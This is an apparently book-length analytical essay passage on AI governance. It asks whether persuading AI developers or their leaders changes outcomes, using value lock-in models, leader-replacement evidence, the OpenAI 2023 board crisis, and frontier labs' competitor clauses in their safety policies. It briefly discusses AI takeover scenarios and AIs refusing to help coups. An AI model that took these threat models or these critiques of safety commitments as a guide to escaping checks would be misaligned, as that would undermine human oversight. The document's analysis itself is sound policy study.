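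A temporary advantage could also secure a longer one. A government sure of holding power for ten years might use them to secure the next twenty, and those to secure forty more, which Forethought calls "lock-in escape velocity". Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes such an advantage in space, where whoever first seizes unclaimed resources in the solar system could have a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth from the sun, and could outgrow everyone else without fighting them.

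The developer's identity matters, though, only if its own values are the ones that last. Forethought says the dominant power could be a company, but mostly discusses countries. If the United States became dominant and dictated what every American AI must do, it would matter a great deal whether the leading company had been American or Chinese, and much less whether it had been Anthropic or OpenAI. Differences between those two would last only in whatever the government left companies to decide.

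The economist Robin Hanson doubts the argument for value lock-in. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a reply to an earlier book by MacAskill, he argues that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values change all the time. Software can be copied forever, but it still goes wrong. He also argues that immortality wouldn't help anyone take over the world, because many immortal beings could keep competing with each other. He thinks a takeover would require an extremely sudden jump in one AI's abilities, which he doesn't expect.

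He also suggests that continued competition may eventually select whichever values spread best, in which case it won't matter much who led at the start. He worries more about strong central institutions that try to prevent this, because they could stop values from changing.

The plan to reload an original AGI partly answers the point about firms, which can't consult an exact copy of their founder. But somebody with power has to keep wanting the check, and the original has to apply its old goals to circumstances nobody had imagined. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky chose lock-in as one of the weakest points of his own case that this may be the most important century in history, and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill isn't confident that the relevant events will happen. He guesses that this century will remove about a third of the variance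 in how valuable the future might be, mostly through events other than human extinction or a takeover by AI.

### Better values and a smaller chance of winning

Suppose that some developer's values will become entrenched, and that a campaigner can improve one developer's values but would slow that developer down by doing so. She then has to compare how much the values would improve with how much less likely they would be to become entrenched.

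Let p be the developer's chance of being the one whose values become entrenched, and v what those values are worth. The rivals' values are worth r. Persuasion raises the worth of the developer's values to v′ and lowers its chance to p′. Without persuasion, the expected value is

pv + (1 − p)r.

With persuasion, it is

p′v′ + (1 − p′)r.

Subtracting one from the other gives

gain = p′(v′ − v) − (p − p′)(v − r).

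The term p′(v′ − v) is the benefit of better values, which counts only if the developer still wins. The other term is the value lost when a rival wins in cases where the developer would have won. In the table, p is 0.3, and v and v′ are 50 and 70 in arbitrary units.

| Worth of rivals' values (r) | Chance after persuasion (p′) | Benefit of better values | Cost of the lost chance | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
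| 40 | 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Any | 0.3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The developer can lose up to two thirds of its chance before persuasion does harm when r is 40, but only about 29 per cent when r is 0. So people who think the other developers are terrible have the most reason to avoid requests that slow down the one they trust.

When r is 50, the rivals' values are exactly as good as the developer's were before persuasion. The developer is then perfectly replaceable in the sense that, without persuasion, it would make no difference which company won. Persuading it still gains 4, which is more than when the rivals are slightly worse. The rivals would not reproduce the improvement in the developer's values, and replaceability makes persuasion safer in this case because, if the developer loses the race, the outcome is no worse than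 it would have been without the campaign.

If a pause leaves the developer's values unchanged, v′ equals v, and only the effect of the lost chance remains in the formula. That effect is harmful if the rivals are worse. The formula omits the other benefits of a pause, such as a lower risk of disaster, so this isn't a complete argument against pausing.

The value of r should describe the rival that receives the lost chance, which may not be a typical rival. Suppose the rivals' values are worth 40 on average, but all of the lost 0.1 goes to a developer whose values are worth 0. The gain is then −1, as in the second row, even though most of the rivals have decent values.

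The change also has to last until entrenchment. In the first row, the campaigner gains 3 if the developer certainly keeps its new values. If competition or a government has an even chance of reversing them before then, the expected v′ falls to 60 and the gain to 1. If the new values have only a one in four chance of surviving, the gain is zero, because the developer has still lost ground by adopting them. And if there is an even chance that the developer would have made the same change without her, with the same loss of speed, her gain is half what the formula gives.

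### When several developers share influence

The formula assumes that one developer's values become entrenched and the other developers' values have no influence. This assumption may be wrong even if lock-in happens. Forethought describes how AGIs could enforce a treaty between two countries indefinitely, if each could verify what the other's military systems would do. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, several powers could also keep their initial shares forever.

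In the simplest version of shared influence, p is the developer's share of influence instead of its chance of winning, and the total value is the average of everyone's values, weighted by their shares. The arithmetic is the same. If its rivals' values are worth 40, a developer that improves its values from 50 to 70 while its share falls from 30 to 20 per cent still adds 3, but the gain is certain rather than an expected value.

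Averages can be misleading, because groups with different values can trade. If one group cares most about ending cruelty to animals and another about settling distant galaxies, each can concede what matters less to it, and both may get nearly everything they want. A developer's first 10 per cent of influence could then be worth far more than its next 10 per cent, and losing part of a large share would do less harm than the formula implies. Forethought notes that these gains from trade are lost under a dictatorship.

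Some values do little good until nearly every developer shares them. If a general needs only one obedient AI to carry out his plan, it hardly matters whether the AIs that would refuse him have 20 or 30 per cent of the market. But if his plan depends on AIs from three companies, because one runs the army's transport, another its communications and another its weapons, any one of those AIs can stop him by refusing.

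MacAskill and Davidson expect AI character to have most of its impact before superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), and several developers may well share influence during that period. An army that wanted protection against coups could divide essential work among suppliers, so that a careful developer with a small share could still block a coup. The army would have to make sure that a general attempting a coup couldn't reassign that developer's work to an AI that obeyed him.

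## Whether a persuaded leader would be replaced

A campaigner who persuades a chief executive may still fail to change the company's policy. The board may dismiss the executive and appoint someone who goes back to the old policy. Directors, investors or a parent company may keep the executive but reverse the decision. The executive may also be unable to act because the company has signed contracts it can't afford to break.

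Even if its leader is persuaded, a company may end up doing roughly what it would have done anyway, and how someone trying to influence the company should respond depends on the reason. If the board would dismiss the leader, she needs to know who would replace him. If the directors would overrule him, she should talk to them as well. If the company has no room to change, it hardly matters whom she persuades.

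Outsiders can't easily tell how free a leader is, because chief executives know roughly what would get them fired and mostly avoid it. If a company hasn't dismissed one in years, its board may allow its leader wide discretion, or its leader may never have tested the board's limits.

### Leaders who resemble the alternatives

In his 2011 doctoral dissertation, *The paths of glory*, the political scientist Gautam Mukunda tried to explain why historians keep finding leaders who made a great difference while social scientists find that leaders hardly matter. His answer, leader filtration theory, has two stages. In the first, organisations usually choose a leader from candidates they have evaluated for years. This screens out unusual people, so the winner, a "filtered" leader, closely resembles those who almost got the job. An unfiltered leader has bypassed the process and may be very different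 from the alternatives. In the second stage, the leader faces constraints inside and outside the organisation, and an unfiltered leader can have a very large impact only if those constraints are weak.

Neville Chamberlain, a filtered prime minister in Mukunda's scheme, wanted much the same policy towards Nazi Germany as others who might have held his office. Where he differed from them, Britain followed their preferences. Winston Churchill was unfiltered, and his unusual preferences decided British policy once he took office.

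Mukunda also tested the theory on historians' rankings of American presidents. Seven of the top ten and eight of the bottom ten were unfiltered, according to Fortune's *Does experience really count for leaders* (2012). In an interview with Koch (2012), *The making of a stellar president*, he said that the United States chooses unfiltered leaders about half the time, so one would expect about five in each group. The result fits his prediction that unfiltered leaders do very well or very badly. But there haven't been many presidents, and anyone who sorts them into types already knows how they turned out. Fortune's reviewer also doubted some of the history, including Mukunda's view that Thomas Jefferson had little to do with the Louisiana Purchase.

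Mukunda also applies the theory to business. He says in Big Think's *Can Leaders Be Measured Like Baseball Players?* that a company will usually do about the same if the runner-up takes over from the person in charge. Chief executives who inherit the job or come from outside are exceptions, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Picking Presidents*. Founders are presumably exceptions too, since nobody selected them. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg all founded or co-founded the AI developers they run, so the theory gives some reason to expect them to differ from whoever would otherwise have had their jobs.

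A filtered chief executive resembles the other candidates when the board chooses him, but no longer does after a campaigner changes his mind. If the board dismisses him, his successor will probably be much like he was before he met the campaigner, and the policy will go back to what it was. A founder's successor is harder to predict. A board that has never had to choose a chief executive might pick somebody more cautious than the founder ever was, or somebody whose main qualification is investors' approval.

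### Deaths and hospital stays

It is hard to measure how much a leader matters, because leaders tend to leave when things are going unusually well or badly. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, because the timing of these deaths had nothing to do with the economy. They compared each country's average growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death, to see whether growth changed more than it usually does in that country.

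In their model,

variance of the change in growth = 2s²/T + 2θ²v(1 − ρ).

The first term is ordinary noise, where s² is the variance of growth from year to year and T is the number of years on each side. In the second term, θ is the effect of a leader's quality on growth, v is how much quality varies between leaders, and ρ is the correlation between one leader's quality and the next one's. If successors are exact copies, ρ is 1 and the second term disappears, however powerful the leaders are. The test therefore detects only leaders who affect growth and differ from their successors.

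The variance was 31 per cent higher than noise alone would produce. If the quality of successive leaders is uncorrelated (ρ = 0), a leader one standard deviation better than another raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. If ρ were 0.75, the same data would imply an effect twice as large, half of which would not show up in the data because successive leaders are similar.

The average change in growth was almost exactly zero, because some countries grew faster after a leader's death and others grew more slowly. China grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9 per cent a year afterwards.

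The effect came from autocracies, where a one-standard-deviation increase in leader quality raised annual growth by 2.1 percentage points. In democracies, Jones and Olken found no detectable effect, though with only 22 deaths they could have missed a moderate one. Among autocracies, the effect was particularly strong in those without political parties, and there was no sign of it in those that had them.

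By analogy, a founder who controls most of a company's votes should be harder to replace than a chief executive who answers to an independent board. The analogy is loose, since a chief executive has far more direct control over the release of a model than a president has over economic growth. Also, a leader who dies may have groomed a successor to continue their policies, whereas a board that dismisses a leader for changing course will look for someone to reverse the change. Evidence from deaths could therefore overstate how long a leader's policies would last after a dismissal.

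Jones and Olken also found that autocrats' deaths led to changes in inflation, but the evidence for changes in trade policy and government budgets was ambiguous at best. How easily a leader can be replaced may depend on the kind of decision.

Evidence about companies is closer to the subject but measures something slightly different. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) matched hospital records to the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. When a chief executive spent ten days in hospital, operating profitability fell by half a percentage point, or 5.8 per cent of its average. The effect was about half as large for other senior managers. Ten days in hospital usually means a much longer absence from work. Employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those who had no hospital stay.

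To check that struggling firms weren't making their bosses ill, the economists repeated the analysis using only illnesses unrelated to stress, and the result held.

When a chief executive is ill for a month, the firm mostly waits for them to come back. Bennedsen and colleagues found no unusual hiring or firing of senior managers around these absences. So the study shows that chief executives contribute something, but not how much of that contribution a permanent successor would supply. In the terms used for the surgeon, the study measures something closer to direct impact than to counterfactual impact.

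The effect was larger in growing firms and in industries with highly educated staff, and AI developers fit both descriptions. It was also larger in firms without boards. But INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen teaches, describes the firms as small and medium-sized, and a small firm may have nobody else who can do the chief executive's work.

A chief executive's death is a closer parallel to replacement, because the firm then needs a successor. A 2010 version of *Do CEOs Matter?* found that chief executives' deaths were associated with declines in firm performance, but board members' deaths weren't. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, concluded that chief executives are important but that many reduce shareholder value. The deaths of old chief executives tend to raise it, so a successor isn't necessarily worse for shareholders.

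None of these company studies measures whether a successor keeps the previous leader's policies. Two chief executives could earn a company the same profit even if only one trained its models to refuse to help with a coup.

### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's directors tried to replace their chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. They had the formal right to do so because the company was controlled by a non-profit board, which was supposed to put its mission ahead of investors' returns. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, told Altman on a video call that he was fired. Four days later the board agreed to take Altman back. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), from the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, retells the episode from a book by the journalist Karen Hao.

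After the board fired Altman, much of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and the board couldn't replace that many people as easily as it could appoint a new chief executive. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was the first to sign the employees' letter asking for Altman's return, although she had earlier complained to the board about his management. Sutskever signed it too. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered to hire Altman and the employees who wanted to follow him, so they could threaten to leave without risking their careers.

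The directors were much easier to replace. Most of those who had voted to dismiss Altman later left the board, and he was still chief executive in November 2026. A campaigner who had spent 2023 persuading those directors would have achieved little by the end of the year, even though the directors held the legal power.

Altman's security may have depended on his not doing what a campaigner would ask. The directors turned against him because they had lost trust in him, not because he had become more cautious. His employees and investors rallied around a leader who was making the company grow. If he had told them to stop training models for a year, the employees would have had less reason to follow him, and Microsoft less reason to hire him. At a company whose staff had joined because they were worried about AI, a similar revolt might protect a leader who slowed down.

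The episode also doesn't show what OpenAI would have done under someone else. A leader can be hard to remove even if a successor would make nearly the same decisions, because employees may be loyal to the leader or fear disruption.

A similar episode at Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, shows that those questions are separate. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, amid reports that he had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort. Nvidia's board rejected his offer to return and then reversed itself, according to Marketplace's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO and chairman* (2026). Employees had left more than 1,600 comments on an internal suggestion thread, including several requests for his return, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman On Jensen Huang* (2026).

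Yet the company seemed to run normally without Huang. Business Standard's *After 11 days as interim CEO, what lies ahead* reports that his stand-in, Colette Kress, told investors it was "business as usual" and raised the forecast for the next year's revenue growth from 70 to about 75 per cent. Eleven days is too short to show what a chief executive contributes to a chip that takes years to design. But the business hadn't collapsed, so that can't be why people wanted Huang back.

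### Founders with votes

A founder who controls the shareholder votes can keep his job without a staff revolt. Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, so other shareholders can't elect a board that would dismiss him. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, concentrated power in Musk's hands when it went public in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

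If a campaigner persuades either of them, a board is unlikely to undo the decision. But nobody can hold him to it, and if he changes his mind a year later, the policy ends. The same control also protects a leader from people who want more caution. The Straits Times notes that Meta for years resisted shareholders who raised policy issues about children's safety, before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it.

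Anthropic divides control in a more complicated way. Its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Seven co-founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. They decide by majority how to use it, so any four of them can outvote all the public shareholders (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

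Even so, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the founders, can elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Boards can normally dismiss chief executives, so directors chosen by the trust could in principle dismiss Amodei against the founders' wishes. But the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

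Someone who wants Anthropic to change course therefore can't rely on persuading Amodei alone, since he has only one vote in seven among the founders. Persuading three others as well would secure a majority, and the change would no longer depend on him alone. Anthropic has also arranged that, once most of the founders have left, their special share will disappear and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which companies once commonly used to resist hostile takeovers, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains.

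Voting control does little to protect founders from the company's financial obligations. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion on hand. Even if all seven founders wanted to pause for two years, they would still have to find the money, unless suppliers let them cancel or they could resell the capacity. They would have far more freedom to change what their models refuse to do, since that needn't interrupt the revenue that pays for the computing power.

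### A 40 per cent chance of removal

Suppose that a campaigner persuades a leader, and that he then has a 40 per cent chance of losing his job before the new policy has any effect. Let q be that chance, E the effect of the policy if he stays, and S the effect if a successor takes over, both compared with an unpersuaded leader who keeps his job. Then

expected effect = (1 − q) × E + q × S.

The table sets E at 100. If the successor restores the old policy exactly, S is zero and 60 per cent of the effect remains.

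| What the successor does | S | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the whole change | 100 | 100 |
| Keeps half of it | 50 | 80 |
| Reverts fully | 0 | 60 |
| Is as much worse than the unpersuaded leader as the persuaded one was better | −100 | 20 |
| Is one and a half times as much worse | −150 | 0 |
| Is twice as much worse | −200 | −20 |

If the successor returns to the leader's original policies, the risk of removal reduces the value of persuasion by less than half. Persuasion does harm on average only if the successor is much worse than the leader was before being persuaded. That could happen if the board overcorrects, or if the most careful employees leave with the dismissed leader. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where the directors tried to check Altman and most of them ended up off the board. This probably left him with fewer critics there than if they had done nothing.

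The campaigner is responsible only for the risk she adds. If the leader already had a 15 per cent chance of losing his job to the same bad successor (S = −100), the expected result without her was −15. With her it is 20, so she improves the expected result by 35.

A leader's decisions can still matter after the leader is replaced. If the board takes six months to dismiss a leader who has ordered a year-long pause, half the pause has already happened. A successor may also decide that retraining a model to remove the values it was given under the previous leader isn't worth it. The successor can easily delete a published promise, but people will notice.

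A board can also overrule the leader without removing him. If the chance of that is one in four when he keeps his job, the 60 per cent falls to 45, assuming the directors reverse the policy completely. If he was asked for restraint, rivals can then offset part of the remaining effect.

The 40 per cent figure depends on the request as much as on the leader. A long pause costs investors a measurable amount of money, and they may well try to remove whoever ordered it. Few boards would dismiss a chief executive over a rule that stops a model from helping generals seize power. If adopting that rule gave the chief executive a 5 per cent chance of being removed, 95 per cent of its expected effect would remain even if every successor deleted it immediately.

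## How developers use the argument about themselves

A chief executive can accept everything a campaigner says about a model's dangers and still refuse to pause. He might say that he too would like the whole industry to slow down, but that if his company stops alone, a less careful one will take the lead, so the responsible choice is to continue.

The conclusion of the numbered argument is only that persuading a developer changes little. This executive goes further, claiming that giving way would do harm. This requires him to believe both that rivals will step in and that they are worse than he is.

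### Anthropic's reasons for not promising to pause

Anthropic makes a version of the argument in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. It described the early versions, which began in September 2023, as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That implied Anthropic would pause whenever the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that implied promise.

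Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

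In the earlier example, a company with a seven-week lead pauses for six months, and its rival ends up about 19 weeks ahead. The pause still delays the frontier by seven weeks, so Anthropic can't object that pausing achieves nothing. To make this claim, it has to think that the rival's 19-week lead would do more harm than the seven-week delay would do good.

Anthropic adds, in both the February version and the July 2026 text, that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. So Anthropic gave up the promise because of a forecast about its rivals, before they had done what it feared.

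Events in the summer of 2026 provided a partial test. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI did this after finding that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, and it didn't make the pause conditional on other developers pausing. But two weeks is shorter than a typical lead, and OpenAI's closest competitors also had safeguards, so this wasn't quite the situation Anthropic had in mind.

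Anthropic (2026) gives reasons besides competition in the post announcing version 3.0. It had found it hard to tell when a model crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial left the question open. Governments had also moved slowly, and a company acting alone might be unable to meet the later requirements. The research organisation RAND had judged that its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, was "currently not possible".

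This last reason depends on competition, because a company without rivals could wait until that level of security became possible, even if it took years. Danger would be difficult to measure even without competition, so someone who proved that no rival would fill the gap would still have to tell Anthropic when to stop.

### From a footnote to the default

Earlier versions of the policy had an exception for reckless competitors. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it might then lower its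 requirements, because the extra risk attributable to it "would be small". If it did, it would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

The size of the extra risk depends on what could go wrong. Suppose that five developers have weak safeguards, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a model and causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 41 per cent. If one developer stops, it falls to 34 per cent, so each adds nearly seven percentage points even though four others are taking the same risk. Now suppose that the danger is a criminal who needs help with a weapon and can get it from any of the five. The fifth developer then adds almost no risk. The footnote's reasoning is therefore much stronger for misuse of a widely available capability than for accidents with a company's own systems.

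Williams and Freund point out that before version 3.0, Anthropic began with strong requirements and could weaken them if rivals didn't match them. It now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

With perfect information about rivals, the two rules might lead to the same decisions, but they differ when nobody knows how careful a competitor is, which is most of the time. The old rule required Anthropic to keep its safeguards until it had grounds for an exception, while the new one requires a delay only once Anthropic has grounds for one.

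Anthropic didn't weaken its existing safeguards. It still promises to maintain its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections whatever its rivals do. These protections include filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons.

### Three promises about competitors

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which competitors' progress or precautions would oblige Anthropic to do more. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic will consider its models highly capable when they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or when automated research appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

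In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It promises to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

This promise covers the period before the closest rival catches up, which is the part of a pause that rivals find hardest to offset. But if seven weeks is a typical lead, the delay may be short. It may also never start, since a competitor seven weeks behind could count as one that will "soon" have such a model.

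In the second situation, every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic then promises to match or exceed their overall level of protection, and to delay until it can.

A single careless competitor can cancel this promise. If there are four competitors and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of being careful enough, the chance that all four are is only 41 per cent. Anthropic also needs strong evidence about each of them, and companies keep much of the relevant information secret.

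The third situation, which applies to models of any capability, is the least demanding. If a competitor has a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

The first two promises leave a large gap between them. Anthropic hasn't promised to delay if it is level with two rivals and one of them is careless. Its rationale describes this same situation, which is likely if several companies stay close to the frontier.

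Anthropic can still choose to pause. It says it would strongly consider pausing in cases that the appendix doesn't cover, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April 2026 that it had always been free to do so. That month it withheld Claude Mythos Preview, although no rule required it to. But because pausing is optional, outsiders can't hold the company to it.

If Anthropic thinks the industry's overall risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish a report explaining how it compares with competitors, how that affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive must approve the report, and so must the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the comparison plays a major role in the decision.

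### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This drew criticism at the time, according to Fortune (2025). The news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) lists four conditions for an adjustment. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

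The last condition rules out very little. If safeguards were rated from 0 to 10, with four developers at 8 and a fifth at 3, all four could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the fifth. Preventing this is left to the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met that condition. If each of the four developers looked only at its own small contribution to the risk, each might conclude that it had met the condition.

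The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is closer to Anthropic's new policy. It recommends some precautions to the whole industry because they would protect society only if every relevant developer adopted them. Whether Google DeepMind itself adopts them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

| Policy | Starting point | What rivals' behaviour can change |
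|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Pause if the required safeguards aren't ready | It may lower the requirements if a rival is reckless |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Keep existing safeguards, with no general promise to pause for stronger ones | It must delay if it is clearly ahead, or to match rivals that are all careful |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Meet the framework's requirements | It may adjust them if a rival is reckless, on four conditions |
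| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommended precautions, some of them for the whole industry | It may not adopt them if others don't |

Only Anthropic's newer policy specifies when information about rivals would require the company to delay. The other policies mainly describe when a company may do less. OpenAI still called its framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026, but by August it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

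### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 as an Anthropic employee, gave a fuller defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), published the day the policy was released. He had helped to develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, an organisation that tests AI models. He says that they wanted to push companies to work harder on precautions and to try out practices that governments could later require, and that a voluntary pause was never one of their core goals.

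Karnofsky thinks the old promise had started to do damage inside Anthropic. If the company had declared that a model was past one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to stop, perhaps for years, and he saw little public benefit in that. Everyone involved therefore had a strong reason to find that the model fell short. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements, but he felt the pressure and expected it to grow.

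He also doubts that stopping would alert others to the danger. For a long time, a company might be unable either to show that its model is safe or to convince anyone else that it is dangerous. He expects that if the company stopped during that time, people would think it deluded and rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He compares this to a game in which the player who is ahead can most credibly offer a draw.

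Karnofsky disagrees with the many people who want companies to coordinate and describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer that all slowed down but nobody dares to go first. He believes that some companies not far behind the frontier, which he declines to name, would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

He can imagine circumstances that would justify a unilateral pause and has a private document about them, but he doesn't trust himself to turn them into a rule in advance.

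That is a reasonable worry about badly written rules, but acting on it leaves a lot to the judgement of people who will be under pressure when they decide. Karnofsky's own account of the thresholds shows how strong that pressure can be. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason to underestimate how dangerous its models were. The new one lets it be more honest about that danger, but gives it a reason to exaggerate how reckless its competitors are, because their recklessness now releases it from a duty to delay.

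### People who relied on the promise

Some of Anthropic's supporters had understood the promise as unconditional. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, commented under Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He called the change a "meaningful breaking of a promise". He says he had also told employees that no company could protect its models from state-backed hackers and that Anthropic would change the rule before it had to comply, but they dismissed this.

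Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revisions and always had an exception for reckless competitors. He accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that. In the discussion that followed, he said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had made important plans because of it.

The exception in the text doesn't fully answer Habryka, because people also rely on what employees tell them. Someone who joined Anthropic or defended it in public because they believed it would stop has a complaint whether or not stopping would have helped. Replaceability is no defence, because a developer that promises not to do something breaks the promise by doing it, even if another developer would have done the same.

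Breaking a promise also makes later ones less useful. All three promises in the appendix are about what Anthropic will do in a situation that hasn't happened yet. A rival deciding whether to be more careful, in the hope that Anthropic will match it, has to consider whether the appendix will still be there when the time comes. Williams and Freund, who came round to the new policy after first reacting negatively, accept that some people now have less confidence in Anthropic. They thought it unlikely that the company would ever have paused, and would rather it said so than left a promise in place that it didn't intend to keep.

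### Every developer has a worse rival

The belief that one's competitor is more dangerous predates Anthropic. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI with others later that year. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, and in 2023 Musk started xAI as another alternative.

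Each of these founders may have been sincere, and some may have been right, but they can't all have been running the safest company. The same argument led each of them to start another AI company, which gave the others one more rival to worry about.

The claim is hard to check. In the formula for entrenched values, the harm from losing ground depends on how much better a developer's values are than its rival's, which nobody has a good way to measure. Safeguards are somewhat easier to compare, but Karnofsky says even Anthropic finds it very hard to know the state of its competitors' precautions or how capable their unreleased models are.

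Believing the argument is also profitable for developers. A company that thinks it must stay at the frontier for everyone's good can raise money, hire researchers and sell its models with a clear conscience. The people who make the argument usually gain from it too. Karnofsky, for example, works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to have it checked by someone who doesn't share them.

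Anthropic's policy requires an external review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one at any time. Otherwise, as Williams and Freund observe, the company sets its own goals and assesses its own work. Karnofsky says the policy doesn't require more outside review because hardly anyone has experience with it, and an unreasonable reviewer with access to private information could do a lot of damage. He says Anthropic is trying to arrange regular reviews anyway.

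An outside reviewer with access to one company can check how dangerous that company's models are, but would also need access to a rival to check the claim that the rival is worse.

### Expecting a race can cause one

A developer that says its rivals will race no matter what it does assumes that their behaviour is fixed. The rivals may be assuming the same about the developer.

Suppose that two developers each value the possible outcomes like this:

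| | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 7 | 4 |

Both developers do best if both pause. Let q be the chance that the other pauses. Pausing is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 7q + 4(1 − q), so pausing is better only if q is more than 4/7, or about 57 per cent. If each thinks the other has an even chance of pausing, both will race. Each will then see the other racing and think its pessimism was justified, although both would have paused if each had thought the other slightly more likely to do so.

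This doesn't work for every kind of rival. If racing alone is worth 12 instead of 7, each developer does better by racing, whatever it expects the others to do. That is a prisoner's dilemma, and the developers need an enforceable agreement to get out of it. The rivals Karnofsky has in mind may be even harder to stop. If they value a joint pause at less than 4, they don't want one even if everyone would keep to it, and only a government could make them stop.

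The dispute is partly about which of these kinds of rival the frontier developers have. Karnofsky says some are of the last kind, but doesn't say which ones or how he knows. The developers may not be sure what they would do in a situation they haven't faced.

In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the same assumption for countries. They argue that racing greatly increases the risk of catastrophe, that the winner might not be able to dominate the loser, and that international cooperation is a realistic alternative with most of the same benefits. If they are right, even a purely self-interested state should prefer to cooperate. But a state that is convinced its rival will race is unlikely to learn this, because it has little reason to propose an agreement and its own racing makes the rival less likely to accept one.

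A developer could reply that its pessimism is based on evidence, since competitors have released dangerous models soon after each other for years. That is fair evidence of how companies act when they all expect each other to hurry, but it doesn't show what they would do if one of them credibly offered to stop alongside the others.

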